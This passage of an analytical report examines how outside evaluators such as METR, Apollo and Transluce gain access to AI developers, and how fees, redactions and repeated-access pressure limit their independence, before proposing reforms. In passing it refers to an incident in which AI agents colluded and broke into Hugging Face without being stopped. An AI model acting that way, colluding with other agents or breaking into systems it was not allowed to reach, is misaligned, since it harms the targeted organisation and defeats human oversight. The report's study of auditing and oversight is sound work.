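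| METR on Anthropic's four incidents (announced in September) | All four incidents | Not mentioned in Anthropic's summary of the agreement | Transcripts from beyond the incident period; staff may share confidential information; eight weeks, extendable | Not mentioned in the summary | Not mentioned in the summary |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic (published in November) | How far AI was speeding up the company's research | No fee; free model use | Private risk report, internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it |
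| Transluce at OpenAI (from December) | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models | Transluce can say if restrictions affected its conclusions, and will list refused requests |

### Scope and access

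On paper, Anthropic gave METR more freedom to investigate its incidents than OpenAI had. METR could not check OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing from the days before 7 July, whereas its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. But the agreement lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, which is welcome. However, METR has no right to an extension, so Anthropic could let the agreement expire even if METR found something alarming in the seventh week.

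Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that the company can still require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

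Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions on the public's behalf. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, so they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But evaluators who work on site use the company's offices, computers and models, so some dependence is hard to avoid. Anthropic's test of independence therefore needs some interpretation, and Anthropic chooses the evaluators.

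OpenAI's embedded assessors have narrower access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not already approved.

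These limits would matter more in an incident investigation than in a general assessment. One of the main unanswered questions about the Hugging Face break-in is why nobody stopped the agents after a team noticed them colluding in May. The answer is probably in messages staff sent each other at the time, or in the memory of someone management would not think to put on a list.

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also agreed not to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives managers a say over testimony that may be about them. An NTSB investigator can record what a factory worker said without Boeing's confirmation.

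One of OpenAI's new agreements divides control of the scope more sensibly. In its next assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI chose the run, but METR will set its own priorities and decide which searches and experiments to try. An incident investigation could work similarly, with the developer and the investigators agreeing on the event and the investigators deciding which questions to pursue. The investigators would also need to be able to extend the period covered if the evidence pointed to earlier events.

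### Why refusing a fee settles less than it seems to

METR's standard policy is to take no payment from developers for independent assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. The $400,000 of model use at OpenAI was under 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR had raised in the previous six months, so losing it would not have threatened METR's survival.

The model access mattered far more than its $400,000 price. METR could get through the transcripts in time only because OpenAI raised its usage limits and removed some safeguards. A donor could have paid for the access, but only OpenAI could have made those changes. An investigator that covers its own costs therefore still depends on the developer.

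An assessor's owners can gain much more from other ties to a developer than from fees. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a rule limited to fees would not cover the possibility of a future sale.

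### What redaction did to the reports

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's August report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing the protection of its intellectual property. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. It also left out some figures, such as the exact length of the transcripts. None of this seems to have hidden a major finding, though readers cannot judge an agent's tone or evasiveness from a paraphrase.

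METR and OpenAI tried to agree on a description of each redaction, to appear where the redaction occurred. In a statement at the front of the report, METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Many of those changes may have been improvements, but a change of emphasis can help a company as much as a deletion can, and the redaction statement does not cover changes of that kind.

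On 14 October METR published its general approach to risk assessment, including how it handles transparency about redactions. In the assessments that followed this approach, METR had the right to disclose whether the developer had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This lets developers protect their secrets but prevents them from presenting an incomplete report as complete.

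METR's study of Anthropic's research in November tested the approach. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

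METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could plausibly be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can see little of the best evidence for this estimate because of redactions, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers most need to see evidence of this kind, because other experts might have interpreted it differently.

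Even so, METR's access gave the public information that Anthropic had not published. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the private version of the same report was less certain, putting the central estimate just below two and adding that the company might plausibly exceed that figure. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

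METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds. Anthropic had the right to redact evidence and used it heavily, yet METR still published a conclusion that the company would probably have preferred to avoid. This suggests that such redaction rights limit readers' ability to check a finding more than investigators' ability to state it.

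A right of approval is worse, because a developer can use it to stop a report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that earlier arrangements required METR to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. The four developers in that study had no such right over the public report, but each could redact or anonymise its own information. Each could also withdraw, without any announcement, at any time before it approved that information for release. Readers would not have known if a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing unwelcome findings.

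### The repeated-access problem

An investigator who needs the developer's permission for the next investigation has a reason to soften the current report. As an invented example, suppose a developer would normally invite an investigator back 90% of the time after each report. The investigator can expect nine more investigations. If one unusually harsh report cuts the chance of the next invitation to 60%, the expected number falls to six. Even an unselfish investigator who believes that every investigation makes AI safer could decide that one blunt paragraph isn't worth losing three investigations.

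METR conceded in its August report that this pressure had affected its judgement calls. In May, when it reported on the study of four developers, it had said that these relationships influenced its decision to let companies withdraw silently and led it to set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It also said it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and had tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies.

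Leaving out comparisons gives up one of the main advantages of an outside investigator, which is the ability to compare developers. The high bar for objecting also weakens METR's statements about redactions, because they depend on METR's view of which redactions are important. An investigator who wants to stay on good terms with the developer may be slower to call a redaction important.

The pressure has two sources, which call for different remedies. One is METR's need for good relationships, a conflict of interest that a less dependent investigator would not have. The other is the worry that a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting anyone in again. Even a wealthy foundation, or a university with no plans to return, would share that worry. Replacing METR would not remove it as long as developers can choose not to be investigated at all.

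Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. He also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to decline the work if it followed the independence rules for accountants.

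METR says it stands by the substantive claims in its reports despite these pressures. The unflattering claims it left out in May were peripheral and poorly supported, so a careful editor with no ties to the companies might have cut them too. But readers can't tell whether METR would have cut an equally weak claim that flattered a company.

METR's record partly supports its defence. Earlier in the year it reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little catastrophic risk through automated research, and told the company that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes to the report. In May METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences. The conclusion on Anthropic's warning threshold in November is further evidence that METR will disagree with a company it hopes to work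 with again.

These examples show that METR's reports can be critical, but not whether they would have been more critical without the relationship. Only the investigators know what they left out, and the experiments on auditors suggest that even they may underestimate how much their role influences them. Publishing both versions of a review is a better safeguard than a general assurance, because readers can see what changed after the company responded.

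Developers need credible investigators too, which gives investigators some bargaining power. An endorsement from a group known to be compliant would be worth little to OpenAI or Anthropic, and few other groups have METR's experience. METR's terms also improved during 2026, as it moved away from company approval and obtained clearer rights to disclose redactions. But this power comes partly from the shortage of evaluators, and as more groups enter the field, developers will find it easier to choose an accommodating one.

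### Better terms

Pooled funding is the easiest reform to design. Developers would pay into a common fund according to their size, and the fund would pay the investigators. Groups without METR's donors could then take part, and investigators could buy model use instead of accepting it as a gift. But METR and Transluce already refuse fees, so for them the fund would remove a fairly small tie to the developer, which would still control access. The fund would also need managers whom the developers could not dismiss, because otherwise developers would influence investigators through the fund instead of the contract.

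Having a third party assign investigators would address the repeated-access problem more directly. If the developer had to accept the third party's choice, it could not punish an investigator for a harsh report by not inviting it back. The Gujarat experiment gives some support for this. Even if there were too few qualified groups to choose from at random, the third party could exclude any with a serious conflict of interest, such as the firm that built the failed test, and appoint the others for fixed terms of several years. A voluntary scheme would be fragile because a developer could leave if it disliked an assignment.

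Investigators also need a right to publish. The strongest version would let them decide what to print and let the developer object only to specific kinds of material, such as unrepaired security flaws, personal data or details that would help someone copy a model. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI already may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Disputed cases are hard to decide because an embarrassing fact can also be a trade secret. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than having no appeal, but everyone who hears the dispute belongs to OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it.

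An outside arbitrator would face hard decisions. Anthropic's stated reason for its November redactions had some merit. If the missing evidence explained how to speed up AI research, publishing it could have helped competitors build dangerous models sooner, which is one of the risks METR exists to study. A sensible rule would require the developer to give a reason for each redaction within a fixed period, perhaps ten days, and let the investigator publish the redacted material if the developer gave none.

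Where secrecy is justified, a sealed copy of the full report could go to a regulator. Transluce's complete findings will go to OpenAI's board committee, which can act on them but oversees the company whose work is being examined. A regulator could check whether the redactions were reasonable and compare reports from several developers. The sealed copy should be the draft finished before the developer commented, so that the regulator could also see changes of emphasis. The British parliamentary committee that asked for an unredacted report has little practical power to force a company based abroad to hand over documents. If a public authority held a copy, legislators could ask it instead. However, developers might show investigators less if they knew that a regulator would receive everything.

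Sealing results would matter most for models that the public cannot use. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on such a model, so under the same restriction METR could have published very little about who did what. The restriction may be tolerable for a general assessment, but it would make a public incident report almost worthless.

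Disclosing every refusal of access would be the easiest reform, since a developer could adopt it without a new law or institution. Transluce plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A list of refusals rarely has to reveal a secret. Readers can see from it where the investigators could not look, and embarrassment over an unreasonable refusal may lead the developer to reverse it. After METR warned in August that its transcripts were incomplete, it was invited to see a fuller set.

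The list should also include refused interviews, rejected staff, early terminations and withdrawals, since an investigator's unreported departure can hide more than a redaction. It would still be incomplete, because investigators can't request records they don't know about and may not ask for something they expect the developer to refuse. Requiring the developer to supply an inventory of relevant records at the start would help with the first problem. An agreement letting investigators draft the questions before the developer comments on them would help with the second.

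Developers are more likely to accept terms like these before an incident than after one. By the time OpenAI and METR reached their agreement on 29 July, OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it had a good idea of which subjects would be embarrassing. A developer that signs before an incident does not know which of its teams, models or decisions an investigator will examine, so it has less reason to exclude any of them.
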